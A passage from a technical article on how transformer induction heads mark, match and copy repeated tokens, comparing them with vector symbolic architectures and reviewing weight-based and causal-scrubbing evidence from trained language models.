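In the six-coordinate example, the position after A scores exactly 1 and all the others score 0. Trained weights can't separate tokens that cleanly. A head that projects the whole vocabulary into 64 dimensions gives different tokens overlapping copies. The key at each position also contains traces of the current token and of whatever other heads and layers have written there. The previous-token head spreads part of its attention over other tokens, so their copies carry the same mark as the previous token's copy. When the induction head attends to B, its output-value matrix passes on only part of B's vector.

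The table gives typical sizes for random vectors of length one, assuming a 768-dimensional stream, 64-dimensional heads, and a read map that is the transpose of the write map.

| Source | Typical size | Does permutation binding share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the copies of different tokens | 0.125 | Yes, but at 0.036 |
| The current token in the key | 0.036 | Yes, at 0.036 |
| Other content of the stream, per component | 0.036 to 0.125 | Yes, at 0.036 |
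| Attention leakage | Depends on the attention pattern | No |
| Loss in copying B to the output | 0.125 | No |

The size of the third source depends on where the other content lies. The head picks up only a twelfth of the squared length of a component that spreads over the whole stream, so the component disturbs the score by about 0.036. But if the component lies entirely within the 64 dimensions that the head reads, the head picks up its full length, and the disturbance rises to about 0.125.

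Permutation binding has no attention leakage because a fixed rule determines which vector gets which mark. It also avoids the copying loss because the clean-up step returns an undamaged vector from its list, even if it picks the wrong one. The other three sources are ordinary cross-talk. A VSA's designer can limit them by choosing what to put in each bundle, whereas all the layers of a transformer write to the same stream.

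### How much attention reaches B

A simple model shows what these sizes do to attention. Let the right position score 1, and treat the scores of n wrong positions as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Before the softmax, the head multiplies every score by a factor b, which stands for the overall size of its query and key weights. If z_i is the score of wrong position i, the right position gets the weight

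e^b / (e^b + Σ_i exp(b z_i)).

The average of exp(bz) over a normal distribution with variance v is exp(b²v/2). Replacing the sum by n times this average gives

weight ≈ 1 / (1 + n exp(b²v/2 − b)).

A larger b helps through the term −b, which widens the gap between the right position and a typical wrong one, but it also hurts through the term b²v/2. This is because a wrong position whose score is too high by some amount gains more weight than one whose score is too low by the same amount loses.

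The table applies the formula to 1,000 wrong positions. In the last three rows, each position holds four extra components of length one.

| Source of the wrong scores | v | b | Weight on the right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies compressed to 64 dimensions | 1/64 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Copies compressed to 64 dimensions | 1/64 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Copies in all 768 dimensions | 1/768 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Compressed copies, extra content spread over the stream | 1/48 | 10 | 0.89 |
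| Compressed copies, extra content in the head's 64 dimensions | 5/64 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Copies in all 768 dimensions, extra content spread over the stream | 5/768 | 10 | 0.94 |

A factor of 10 is plausible for a trained head, because the Gemma 7B previous-token head described earlier separated its target from the current position by at least 10.6.

At b = 10, compression alone lowers the weight on B only from 0.95 to 0.91. Extra content in the dimensions that the head reads lowers it far more. The low weight at b = 5 is mostly due to dilution, since 1,000 positions with a score of 0 would leave B a weight of only 0.13 even without noise.

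Attention leakage also acts mainly through dilution. Suppose the previous-token head puts half its weight on the token before and spreads the rest thinly over the text. Every copy is half as strong, which has the same effect as halving b, so the weight on B falls from 0.91 to 0.11. The induction head can compensate by doubling its own weights. Doubling doesn't help if the other half of the attention goes to a single token further back, because that token's copy is as strong as the right one.

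### What the formula leaves out

Replacing the sum by its average is safe when b√v is small. In the row with v = 5/64, b√v is 2.8, and a few unusually high scores make up much of the sum. Most texts have fewer of these scores than the average implies, so the formula somewhat underestimates the weight. Accounting for the variation of the sum raises the mean weight in that row from 0.31 to about 0.35.

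The formula also sets the right match's score to exactly 1, although the extra content disturbs that score too. Four components in the head's own dimensions give the score a typical error of 0.25. Under the formula, a right match that scores 0.75 gets 4% of the attention and one that scores 1.25 gets 84%, so few individual cases are close to the average of 0.31.

Compression affects the correct match even without any extra content. A random projection to 64 dimensions changes a vector's squared length by about 18%, up or down, so some tokens match themselves less strongly than others. With v = 1/64 and b = 10, the weight then varies between about 0.63 and 0.98. Each token's error is fixed, so the same tokens would match weakly in every text.

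Real token vectors are also correlated. A component that all tokens share does no harm, since the softmax cancels it, but similar tokens reduce B's weight. Suppose ten positions each follow a token whose copy overlaps with A's by 0.8. Each gets e^(−2), or 14%, of the weight that B gets, and together they reduce B's weight from 0.91 to 0.41. The formula misses this kind of error because a normal distribution with variance 1/64 would almost never produce a score of 0.8. Token vectors that use only part of the space have a milder effect. If the copies effectively filled only 20 of the 64 dimensions, v would be 1/20 and B's weight would be 0.64.

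### The softmax as clean-up

A VSA's clean-up step keeps only the best match, a rule known as winner-take-all. The softmax is a gradual version of this rule and approaches it as b grows.

Without the softmax, the circuit would hardly work. Suppose a head used the raw scores as weights and added up the values. With 1,000 wrong positions, each with a typical weight of 0.125, the unrelated values would add up to a vector of length 4, while B would contribute a vector of length 1. With the softmax at b = 10, the output is 0.91B plus a remainder of length about 0.006. Even at b = 5, where B's weight is only 0.11, the remainder has a length of about 0.03. Spreading attention thinly therefore weakens the copy of B but hardly corrupts it, as long as the other tokens are unrelated and none of them occurs very often.

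In the noisy case with v = 5/64, the lost attention is spread less evenly. The highest of 1,000 wrong scores is typically about 0.91, which gives that position 40% as much weight as B, so the head copies a recognizable wrong token along with the right one.

No value of b can correct a wrong ranking. With v = 5/64, pure winner-take-all would choose B about 84% of the time if B's score were exactly 1, and about 64% of the time if that score had the typical error of 0.25. With v = 1/64 and no error in the right match's score, a wrong position would almost never win.

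Longer texts need a larger b, but not much larger. With v = 1/64, a weight of 0.9 on B requires b = 9.9 for 1,000 wrong positions and 15.6 for 100,000. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reaches the same rule from a signal-to-noise analysis, in which the matched score has to grow with the logarithm of the number of distractors. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses a version without any assumption about the noise. If the right score exceeds each of the ℓ − 1 others by at least g, the right position's weight is at least

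1 / (1 + (ℓ − 1) e^(−g)).

Adler derives a minimum width for heads from this. If queries and keys consist of d_k entries of size 1, a perfect match scores d_k, which a transformer usually divides by √d_k, leaving √d_k. For √d_k to exceed log ℓ by a fixed margin, d_k must grow with (log ℓ)². *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) finds the same squared logarithm for softmax attention, but finds that without the softmax the required width grows in proportion to the number of stored items. Adler's minimum depends on the fixed size of the entries. A narrower head with larger query and key weights could produce the same gap between scores, though not the same low overlap between copies.

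Clean-up is harder when the memory may hold none of the candidates. Frady and colleagues call this case detection and distinguish it from classification, where one of the candidates is always right. Detection needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In an induction head, the start marker's fixed score can serve as this threshold. A marker score of 5 was enough in the example without noise. With v = 1/64 and 1,000 positions, that score would give the marker only 6% of the attention when no position matches, because the many small errors together outweigh it. Raising the score to 9 gives the marker 79%, but then B gets only 68% when there is a match. Doubling b to 20 and setting the marker score to 15 brings both figures to about 99%.

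### How much one vector can hold

VSA theory asks a related question: how many vectors can one sum hold before the test for a particular one starts to fail? Suppose a vector of d dimensions holds k items, each marked with its place, and the reader picks the best of D candidates for one place. By the formula given earlier, the right candidate leads a wrong one by about √(d/k) standard deviations on average, so the chance that a given wrong candidate wins is at most about ½ exp(−d/4k). Frady and colleagues combine the chances for all D − 1 wrong candidates into an error rate ε and solve for the dimension:

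d ≈ 4k [ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)].

The required dimension grows in proportion to the number of stored items but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error rate of 1%, each stored item needs about 59 dimensions. So a vector of 768 dimensions could hold 13 tokens in order, and a text of 1,000 tokens would need about 59,000 dimensions.

The induction circuit uses a separate vector for each position rather than one for the whole text, so k counts only the components at one position. The length of the text affects D, the number of positions the head compares. For about 1,000 positions, an error rate of 1% requires 43 dimensions per component, or 216 for five components. A permutation over 768 dimensions has enough, but a single 64-dimensional head doesn't. This agrees with the softmax calculation, where four extra components barely reduced the weight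 at full width but reduced it to 0.31 in the head's 64 dimensions.

The dimension formula is an approximation that applies when errors are rare, and it underestimates how much a crowded vector can hold. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, Frady and colleagues find that recoverable information peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per dimension, while their best approximation for near-perfect recall gives 0.27. At that peak, some symbols are already misread. Such errors might be tolerable in a language model if other parts of the network can correct them, though an induction head that copies a wrong token does more harm than one that copies nothing.

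*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves bounds of the same form without treating the noise as normal. One of its theorems, applied to tests for single symbols, implies that a dimension of order k log(M/δ) is enough to get all M tests right with probability at least 1 − δ. Permuted sequences have a separate bound, because a vector and its shifted copy are not independent. This bound grows with the square of the number of times that any one symbol appears. That count is 1 in a stream that holds B + ρA and 2 for the text "A A", so two roles add only a constant factor. The bounds don't specify the constants, so they can't settle whether 64 dimensions are enough.

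Clarkson and colleagues also analyse a VSA that rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 after each addition. If five vectors are added one at a time, the first agrees with the final result in only 53% of its coordinates, compared with 50% by chance. The residual stream uses plain addition, which has no such decay.

A head is also limited in how many token pairs it can link. For heads that link every token to an arbitrary partner, Adler proves that the total width of all queries and keys must grow roughly as the number of links divided by the width of the stream. An induction head's 50,000 links, one from each token to its own copy, all follow one rule, which the single matrix R^T expresses for every token at once. Adding more tokens to M, the explicit read map that Bietti and colleagues give, doesn't crowd it either. For 50,000 random tokens in 768 dimensions, the sum Σ_k w(k) w(k)^T is close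 to 65 times the identity, so M is close to 65R^T.

### What a learned read map can filter

Undoing a permutation passes on everything in the bundle at full length. A learned read map can instead ignore directions that carry nothing useful.

In the earlier case with v = 5/64, if the four extra components always lie along the same four directions, with strengths that vary by position, a read map can drop those directions and keep the other 60 of its 64 dimensions. The right match falls from 1 to about 0.94, but the interference disappears, and the weight on B rises from 0.31 to 0.85. If the extra components pointed in different random directions at every position, dropping them all would also drop the copies.

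Bietti and colleagues show how training can produce such a filter. In their example, a matrix has to predict token y from the sum w(y) + p_t, where p_t is the vector of a random position that has nothing to do with the answer. One gradient step from zero gives

W = (η/N) Σ_k u(k) (μ_k − μ)^T.

Here η is the step size, N the number of tokens, u(k) the output vector of token k, μ_k the average input when the answer is k, and μ the average of all inputs. Positions occur equally often with every answer, so μ_k and μ contain the same average position vector, and subtracting μ from μ_k removes it. The remaining terms link each token's vector to its output. When the matrix is applied to a new position vector, the result comes only from that vector's small random overlaps with the token vectors.

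The result assumes unlimited data and nearly orthogonal vectors, and it concerns an output matrix, not a query-key matrix. But the gradient for a read map also averages over many texts, so content unrelated to the match should drop out in a similar way. Training may still keep content that is correlated with the match, such as a component that tends to appear at positions that follow an A.

Frady and colleagues tested how much filtering can improve recall in a VSA by replacing the usual readout with the Wiener filter, the linear map that minimizes the average squared error. It multiplies the usual readout by the inverse covariance of the stored vectors, so directions in which these vectors vary a lot get less weight. The filter improved recall considerably when the number of items times the alphabet size was not much more than the number of dimensions, but the advantage disappeared for larger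 alphabets. Training the symbols' vectors together with the readout brought no further gain.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is far beyond that range. A linear filter therefore can't do much about overlap between random tokens, which fill all dimensions about equally. Filtering is more promising for position vectors and frequent features, provided they occupy few directions. The experiments also show that filtering is compatible with permutations, since these networks marked the items with a permutation and read them with a learned map. An ordinary VSA can't filter because its readout is fixed.

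Several heads can reduce noise further if they read different dimensions. Adler tested this with the frozen token vectors of GPT-2 small, so the embeddings had realistic correlations. A one-layer model received 16 pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 6,144, with each pair stored as the plain sum of two vectors. Given a query token, the model had to recall a second token it had learned to associate with the query, find the pair containing that second token, and output the other member.

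With one head, accuracy never rose above about 81%, even when the head was 512 dimensions wide. Several heads with the same total width came close to 100%. Part of this gap may come from training difficulties, because some of the single-head runs failed completely. The task also uses arbitrary partners, for which no single rule like R^T exists, so an induction head should suffer less from this kind of interference. Using more heads did not always help, since eight heads of 8 dimensions each did worse than fewer, wider ones.

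### Copying B to the output

After the match, the induction head has to turn B's vector into a higher output score for B. In the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, the output matrix that does this is

Σ_k u(k) (V w(k))^T,

where V is the head's value matrix. It links the transformed vector of each token to that token's output vector. B's position also holds RA and other content, but the matrix has no entry for these, so they affect the output scores only through random overlaps.

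That matrix has full width and handles 65 characters, whereas an ordinary head passes on 64 numbers, which have to single out B among perhaps 50,000 tokens. The softmax formula applies here too, with tokens in place of positions. Suppose the model has no other information about the next token, and the head raises B's output score by b. The other tokens' scores change by random amounts, typically b/8. With n = 50,000 and v = 1/64, B's probability is 0.17 at b = 10 and 0.92 at b = 15. If two induction heads each add 10, for a total of 20, B's probability exceeds 0.99, even if both heads pass on the same 64 dimensions.

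These probabilities assume that the head attends to B alone. With a weight of 0.91 on B, a nominal push of 15 shrinks to 13.7, and B's probability falls from 0.92 to about 0.79. In ordinary text, the rest of the model has usually ruled out most of the vocabulary already, so a smaller push is enough.

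## What the weights of trained models show

The noise estimates assumed that the read map is the transpose of the write map. In a trained model both maps are known matrices, so researchers can multiply them and check how well they fit together.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues first measured how much of one head's output another head reads. For K-composition, their score is

‖MR‖ / (‖M‖ ‖R‖),

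where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In their two-layer model, the score singled out one first-layer head, the previous-token head, whose output several second-layer heads read through their keys. These were the induction heads.

The useful range of the score is narrow. Suppose R writes to 64 directions of a 768-dimensional stream, M reads 64 directions, and neither map stretches any of them. The score is about 1/√768, or 0.036, if the two sets of directions are unrelated, and 1/√64, or 0.125, if they coincide. Two heads that share only one direction out of 64 score about 0.039, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

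The score is also the same for M and −M, although with −M the induction head gives equal tokens the lowest attention score instead of the highest. A high score therefore means that the induction head reads the copies, but it may not compare them correctly.

Elhage and colleagues later found a bug behind their published diagram of these scores. Each map is the product of two smaller matrices, M = W_Q^T W_K and R = W_O W_V, so

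MR = W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V.

To save computing time, their code moved factors from one end of this product to the other. This leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the norm. One version computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T instead.

This product contains W_V W_Q^T, which compares the directions that the previous-token head reads from a token with those that the induction head's query reads. In the example with 64 coinciding directions, the correct norm is 8 whatever the query reads. The faulty norm is 8 if the query reads the same directions as the previous-token head, but about 2.3 if it reads unrelated ones. The bug turned a general measure of communication between heads into something closer to a test of whether they read the same directions. Elhage and colleagues note that the faulty measure responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.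 The corrected diagram keeps the link from the previous-token head and adds others, including those from the head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Positive eigenvalues

To test the matching, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the match matrix, written in terms of tokens. An eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the combination tends to match its own copy. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. The match matrices of the induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as did the matrices through which these heads copy tokens to the output.

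The heads were selected by composition scores computed from the same matrices, but this gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The scores use norms, which don't depend on sign.

The test has a different weakness, which they also point out: a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still mismatch some tokens. For example, suppose the match matrix for a vocabulary of two tokens is

| Query | Copy of token 1 | Copy of token 2 |
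|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Token 2 | 2 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Token 1 scores highest against its own copy, as it should, but token 2 scores higher against the copy of token 1 than against its own. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that the average score of a token against its own copy is positive.

### Three scores during training

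In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked the fit between the two maps as a small model learned to copy. The model had two attention layers with one head each, a 64-dimensional stream and rotary encoding. Each 64-token training text included a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. For the main test, they used 25-token segments and a different token distribution, so the model needed a general copying rule to do well.

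Their diagonal score is

z = (mean of the diagonal entries of MR − mean of all entries) / (standard deviation of all entries).

If MR is a multiple of the identity plus noise, z is a signal-to-noise ratio. When the average entry is close to zero, z is also roughly the sum of the eigenvalues divided by ‖MR‖, which relates it to the earlier test. For unrelated maps, z is near 0. Its maximum is about the square root of the rank, or about 8 for a 64-dimensional head.

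The subspace-matching score takes the ten directions to which R writes most strongly and the ten that M reads most strongly on the key side. It then finds the highest cosine similarity between any vector in the first subspace and any vector in the second. The score is lenient in a small model, because two random ten-dimensional subspaces reach about 0.67 in 64 dimensions, compared with about 0.2 in 768. Song and colleagues got similar results when they averaged over directions instead of taking the best pair, and when they used 5, 15 or 20 directions.

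The token-matching ratio is the share of tokens whose highest matching score is with their own copy. Chance would give 1/64, or 1.6%. This ratio comes closest to measuring what the circuit requires, but it ignores how far the correct score exceeds the others, and the softmax output depends on that margin.

All three scores rose abruptly around step 2,000, just as the test error fell. The first head began to attend to previous tokens and the second to the right continuations at about the same time. Three larger models, with up to eight layers and eight heads per layer, had similar sharp transitions in their errors.

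Comparison with memorizing models strengthens the result. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools it could memorize the segments and do well on familiar texts, but with a pool of 100 the scores developed quite differently from those of a model that learned the rule. The fit between the maps therefore accompanies general copying rather than low training error.

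Step 2,000 is specific to this setup, where it corresponds to 6.4 million tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that batch size and context size together predict when induction heads form, whatever the size of the model. They also found that it matters how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training data.

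The rank limit of ordinary heads does not apply to the small model. It has one head per layer, and that head is as wide as the residual stream, so MR can come close to the identity on the whole space.

### All the comparisons in one small model

The scores so far summarize the match matrix in a single number. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) instead wrote out every matrix of a two-layer, attention-only model in terms of its tokens and positions. The model had 32 tokens and 32 positions, and it learned to look up an item's label in a list of item-label pairs.

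Each matrix had one dominant diagonal or subdiagonal, with weaker noise elsewhere. The first layer linked each position to the one before it. The second layer compared the current token with the copied one, and the output layer turned the retrieved token into a prediction. Its weights show that the model learned the version of the circuit that copies tokens. It could in principle have used the version that copies positions, because it added position vectors to its residual stream.

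They then analysed a simplified model that places copies next to the original vectors instead of adding the two together. They assumed that training starts from zero weights, uses unlimited data, and draws tokens and positions from distributions that are unchanged by any rotation. Under these conditions, they proved that training changes only 19 numbers, however large the model is. Each number multiplies either an identity matrix or a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's position.

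Four of the 19 numbers are weights for the four token comparisons in the earlier table of the match score: current token with copy, current with current, copy with current, and copy with copy. In experiments, only the weight for current token with copy became large, along with one number for the first layer's attention and one for the output. Training only these three numbers produced the circuit slightly sooner than training all 19. When only these three are trained, the time until the circuit appears grows with the square of the text's length.

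This is direct evidence that training can favour the wanted comparison and leave the other three weak, which the fit between M and R alone can't show. But the simplified model has no write map, because its copies get their own coordinates by design. Its match matrix is an exact multiple of the identity because no direction in the artificial data is special, whereas real token vectors have special directions, and a head can perform better by weighting them unequally.

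### Matching in pretrained models

Song and colleagues also tested ten openly available models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. They ranked each model's heads by their attention on repeated random tokens and paired the ten strongest previous-token heads with the ten strongest induction heads. These pairs had clearly higher diagonal scores and better-aligned subspaces than random pairs of heads.

Later experiments used only heads that belonged to at least one pair with a diagonal score of 2.3 or more. In GPT-2, the highest possible score is about 8. A score of about 2.2 (√5) could come from a perfect match in five of a head's 64 directions or from a noisier match across many more. The cutoff therefore rules out chance matches but doesn't show how much of a token's identity the two maps preserve.

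A high score also doesn't mean that one head supplies the other. In GPT-2, head 9.3 is one of the selected previous-token heads, but none of the selected induction heads is in a later layer, so 9.3 can't supply their keys. Its write map still fits the read map of at least one of them, perhaps because several heads use the same code for tokens.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had less success with the composition score in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components, and scored each component separately. This makes a narrow channel much easier to see. In the idealized case above, one shared direction raises the whole pair's score from 0.036 to 0.039, but raises its own component's score to 0.125.

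The method worked well for inhibition heads, which stop a later head from copying a name that the text has repeated. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the head's average. Removing the best component from an inhibition head usually weakened the effect on the later head by 7 to 14%. A duplicate-token head used two components to pass on its signal. But Merullo and colleagues found no outlier component between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5.

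The difference makes sense because one number can indicate which of two names to avoid, but an induction head has to distinguish thousands of tokens. If 4.11 spreads a token's identity evenly over many components, no single component will stand out, but the diagonal score can still detect the match because it adds up small contributions from all directions. Both 4.11 and 5.5 passed Song and colleagues' cutoff, though not necessarily as a pair.

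Merullo and colleagues also showed that a narrow channel has limited capacity. They varied the activity of three inhibition components while GPT-2 performed a task that required identifying the missing item in a list. Different regions of this three-dimensional space directed attention to different items, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten items, so a channel this narrow would be of little use for carrying token identity.

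### Several heads, one code

The strongest evidence from Song and colleagues comes from changing the weights. They shuffled the read maps among the selected induction heads, so that each head received another's M. As a control, they replaced the read maps with those of random heads outside the group. They did the same with the write maps of the previous-token heads. They tested the model on predicting the third copy of a random segment.

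Shuffling within the group lowered the probability of the correct tokens only mildly, while maps from outside the group lowered it considerably. Song and colleagues plot these effects but don't give percentages in the text.

This tells us more than the subspace-matching score, because two previous-token heads can write to the same 64-dimensional subspace but arrange the tokens differently within it. A read map suited to one head would then decode the other's output incorrectly. If the read maps are interchangeable, the heads must share at least part of the arrangement as well as the subspace.

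The strength of this evidence varies between models. Only one previous-token head in Falcon 7B passed the selection, so there was nothing to shuffle on the write side. In some newer models, several heads share one key matrix by design, so they read the same subspace regardless of training. In Llama 3 8B, each key matrix is shared by four heads, and four of the ten selected induction heads (5.8 to 5.11) share the same one. GPT-2's results are easier to interpret because every head has its own key matrix.

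In a second experiment, they combined the read maps of the selected induction heads and extracted the directions that these heads read most strongly. They call the result the bridge subspace. It had 50 dimensions in GPT-2, out of 768, and about one twentieth of the stream's width in the other models. They then edited the read maps of the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores in two ways:

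| Edit | What the keys can use | Effect on copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Only the bridge subspace | Mild loss |
| Remove | Everything except the bridge subspace | Large loss |

The heads still copy well when their keys can use only those 50 dimensions, which suggests that the damage from removing them is not just general disruption. Fifty is also small compared with the up to 448 dimensions that seven separate induction heads could read in GPT-2. That copying still works with 50 dimensions agrees with the softmax estimate. With 1,000 wrong positions and a scaling factor of 10, going from 64 to 50 dimensions lowers the expected weight on B only from 0.91 to 0.89, if the right match keeps its full strength.

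Song and colleagues describe an ideal case in which every previous-token head has the write map VU^T and every induction head has the read map UV^T, plus noise. U and V each consist of r orthogonal directions of length one. R then reads a token's components along U and writes them along V, and M reverses this. Since V^T V is the identity,

MR = U V^T V U^T = U U^T.

This is a projection. It leaves the part of a token that lies along U unchanged and drops the rest, so it matches tokens well if they differ enough along U.

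If three heads use a shared code to write the same copy of A, the copy is three times as strong relative to the current token. It is no more detailed, because the three heads together carry only the dimensions that one of them could carry.

Heads that all use the same R also can't offset leakage by marking the previous token differently from the one two back. In this respect the circuit resembles permutation binding, which marks a given role with the same operation wherever it occurs.

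The copying step seems to work similarly. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sums the output-value matrices of the strongest token induction heads to form a "token lens", which extracts information about a word's written form. The same sum over concept induction heads extracts the word's meaning. This suggests that the heads in each group transmit a common kind of information about B, but it doesn't show how previous-token heads mark A.

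### What a large diagonal leaves open

A match matrix close to the identity doesn't determine the write map. For any invertible matrix S, replacing R by SR and M by MS⁻¹ leaves MR unchanged. The eigenvalues, the diagonal score and the token-matching ratio can therefore be the same whether the write map is a permutation, a rotation or a severe distortion.

Suppose R moves three coordinates into a separate subspace and multiplies them by 3, 1 and 1/3, and M moves them back and multiplies them by 1/3, 1 and 3. Then MR is the identity on those coordinates, so the match is perfect. But R's copies of equally long vectors can differ in length by a factor of up to 9, and M triples any noise in the third direction. R is far from an isometry (a map that preserves lengths) and even further from a permutation.

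A model can pass these tests even if the copy isn't separate. If R and M are both the identity, MR is too, and every score based on it is perfect. But this is the plain copy described at the beginning, which makes the current token indistinguishable from the one before. Ruling it out also requires checking that M responds weakly to tokens in their original form, as Muşat and colleagues did for a small model. Knittel and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's matrices are nearly orthogonal doesn't rule it out, because the identity is also orthogonal.

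For models with many layers, the product of two matrices is also an incomplete description, because a previous-token head in layer 4, for example, reads a stream that earlier layers have changed, not the original token vectors. With rotary encoding, the read map also depends on the distance between query and key. Merullo and colleagues regard this dependence as an obstacle to computing composition scores. Song and colleagues mostly used the matrix for zero distance, but found no significant change in the small model at distances of 5 to 20.

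Scores for pairs of heads can also miss a match that several heads produce together. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) trains transformers on sequences with several independent hidden factors, which the models represent in orthogonal subspaces. The heads divided the work in different ways, with some handling one factor, some working on a factor jointly, and some contributing to several. Training constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so a single head can look meaningless even when the sum follows the theory precisely. A low diagonal score for one pair is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't supply a usable copy.

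Song and colleagues tested ten pretrained models, all from 2024 or earlier, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Their results don't cover the strongest current models. The tests require a model's weights, which the developers of the leading closed models don't publish, so outside researchers can't check whether those models use the same kind of code.

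## How reliably trained models match and copy repeated tokens

Even if the read and write maps fit together well, a model may not continue "A B ... A" with B. The induction head may not attend to B's position, or it may attend there but pass on too little of B. Even when the head copies B cleanly, the model may score another token higher because training made that token likely after A. The weights alone don't show how often each failure happens, so the evidence has to come from the model's predictions and from experiments that disable or replace parts of it.

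### Variation between tokens

An ideal induction circuit would work equally well for every A and B. An informal experiment tested this on a two-layer attention-only model from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, with 256 dimensions and eight heads per layer. Each text contained ten random tokens, then A and B, ten more random tokens, and A again. A second text had the same tokens in shuffled order, except for the final A, so B hardly ever followed A. If P is the probability of B at the end of the first text and P₀ its probability at the end of the second, the induction strength is

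log(P / (1 − P)) − log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)).

A rise from 0.1% to 50%, for example, gives a strength of 6.9. Both texts contain B and end in A, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of learned word pairs and leaves mainly the effect of matching and copying.

The experiment tested the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, averaging over 256 texts with each token as A and 256 with it as B. Almost all tokens had fairly high strengths, so the model doesn't save space by handling only a small set of tokens. But the strengths varied widely between tokens, by about as much for A as for B.

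The similar spread counts against the idea that R writes a compressed copy of A into a separate subspace. If it did, copying B would take more precision than matching A, so the results should vary more for B. The flipped-sign copy, B − A, fits the similar spread better because it requires both tokens to stay nearly intact.

A could also vary for other reasons. Crowding is unlikely to be one, since by the earlier noise formula the right position gets over 99% of the attention in a text of 23 tokens, even with 32-dimensional heads. But the previous-token head could write weaker copies of some tokens, or some tokens could match their own copies too weakly to draw the induction head's attention. Both would be failures in matching A, and are possible with separate subspaces.

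Induction also raised the probability of tokens whose output vectors were similar to B's. The induction strength for these tokens was roughly halfway between that for B and that for random tokens. This copying error suggests that the head passes on a compressed version of B. The strength fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, but only a little from there to the 15th nearest. One proposed explanation is that B's presence in the text has some further effect that neither account of the copy predicts.

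Geometry alone could produce the same large first drop followed by a nearly flat stretch. If the head copies linearly, raising each token's score in proportion to its overlap with B, then B gets the full increase. Among 50,000 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the nearest to B would overlap with it by about 0.25 and the 15th nearest by about 0.21. Real tokens have closer neighbours than this, but linear copying would still produce the same overall pattern.

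### What the simple account leaves out

Redwood Research developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. An explanation of a circuit implies that some of the network's internal activity doesn't matter. The test replaces this activity with activity from another text and checks whether the model still predicts as well as before.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied the test to another two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used ordinary web text and tested only predictions after tokens for which induction tends to help. Feeding the two induction heads a different text raised the prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this difference each explanation recovered.

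In the simple account, the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their keys only from the previous-token head's copy, and their values only from the token at the attended position. The table gives the recovery, in percent, when the researchers scrubbed the queries, keys or values separately and when they scrubbed all three. (These aren't true shares, since the measure can fall below 0 or exceed 100.)

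| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also uses the actual attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
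| Also allows for unusual positions of the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The last two accounts recover slightly less than the one above them but explain more, because they describe what the heads do instead of leaving them intact.

The values column shows that the simple account describes the copying of B fairly well. Most of what it misses is in the matching, especially the queries. Three first-layer heads often attend to the current token and its earlier copies. These copies all have the same vector in the first layer, so each head adds the same transformed version of A whichever copy it attends to. If D is the sum of these transformations, the query contains A + DA, and the match matrix becomes (I + D)^T MR. Training can adjust M to account for D.

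In the scrubbed model, the query contains A + DY, where Y comes from the other text and usually differs from A. The test therefore replaces DA with misleading content, which penalizes an incomplete account more than removing DA would. So the 51% doesn't mean that A alone provides half of the match.

The improvement from using the last three tokens suggests that the heads respond more strongly when the token before A also matches, as in "X A B ... X A", than when only A matches. The longer match helps when A has had two different successors, since A alone doesn't determine which one to copy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adaptive induction heads that learn to attend to the successor in the right context.

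The previous-token head also sometimes attended to an earlier token. In "I've", whose apostrophe takes up two tokens in this model, it attended from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". From the token after "a", it attended two tokens back, skipping "a". Allowing for a few such cases raised the overall recovery from 86% to 89%. At these positions, the copy is marked as "the token before" but contains an earlier token, so an induction head that matches on the actual predecessor can miss the match. Skipping "a" may still help prediction, because many different words can follow it.

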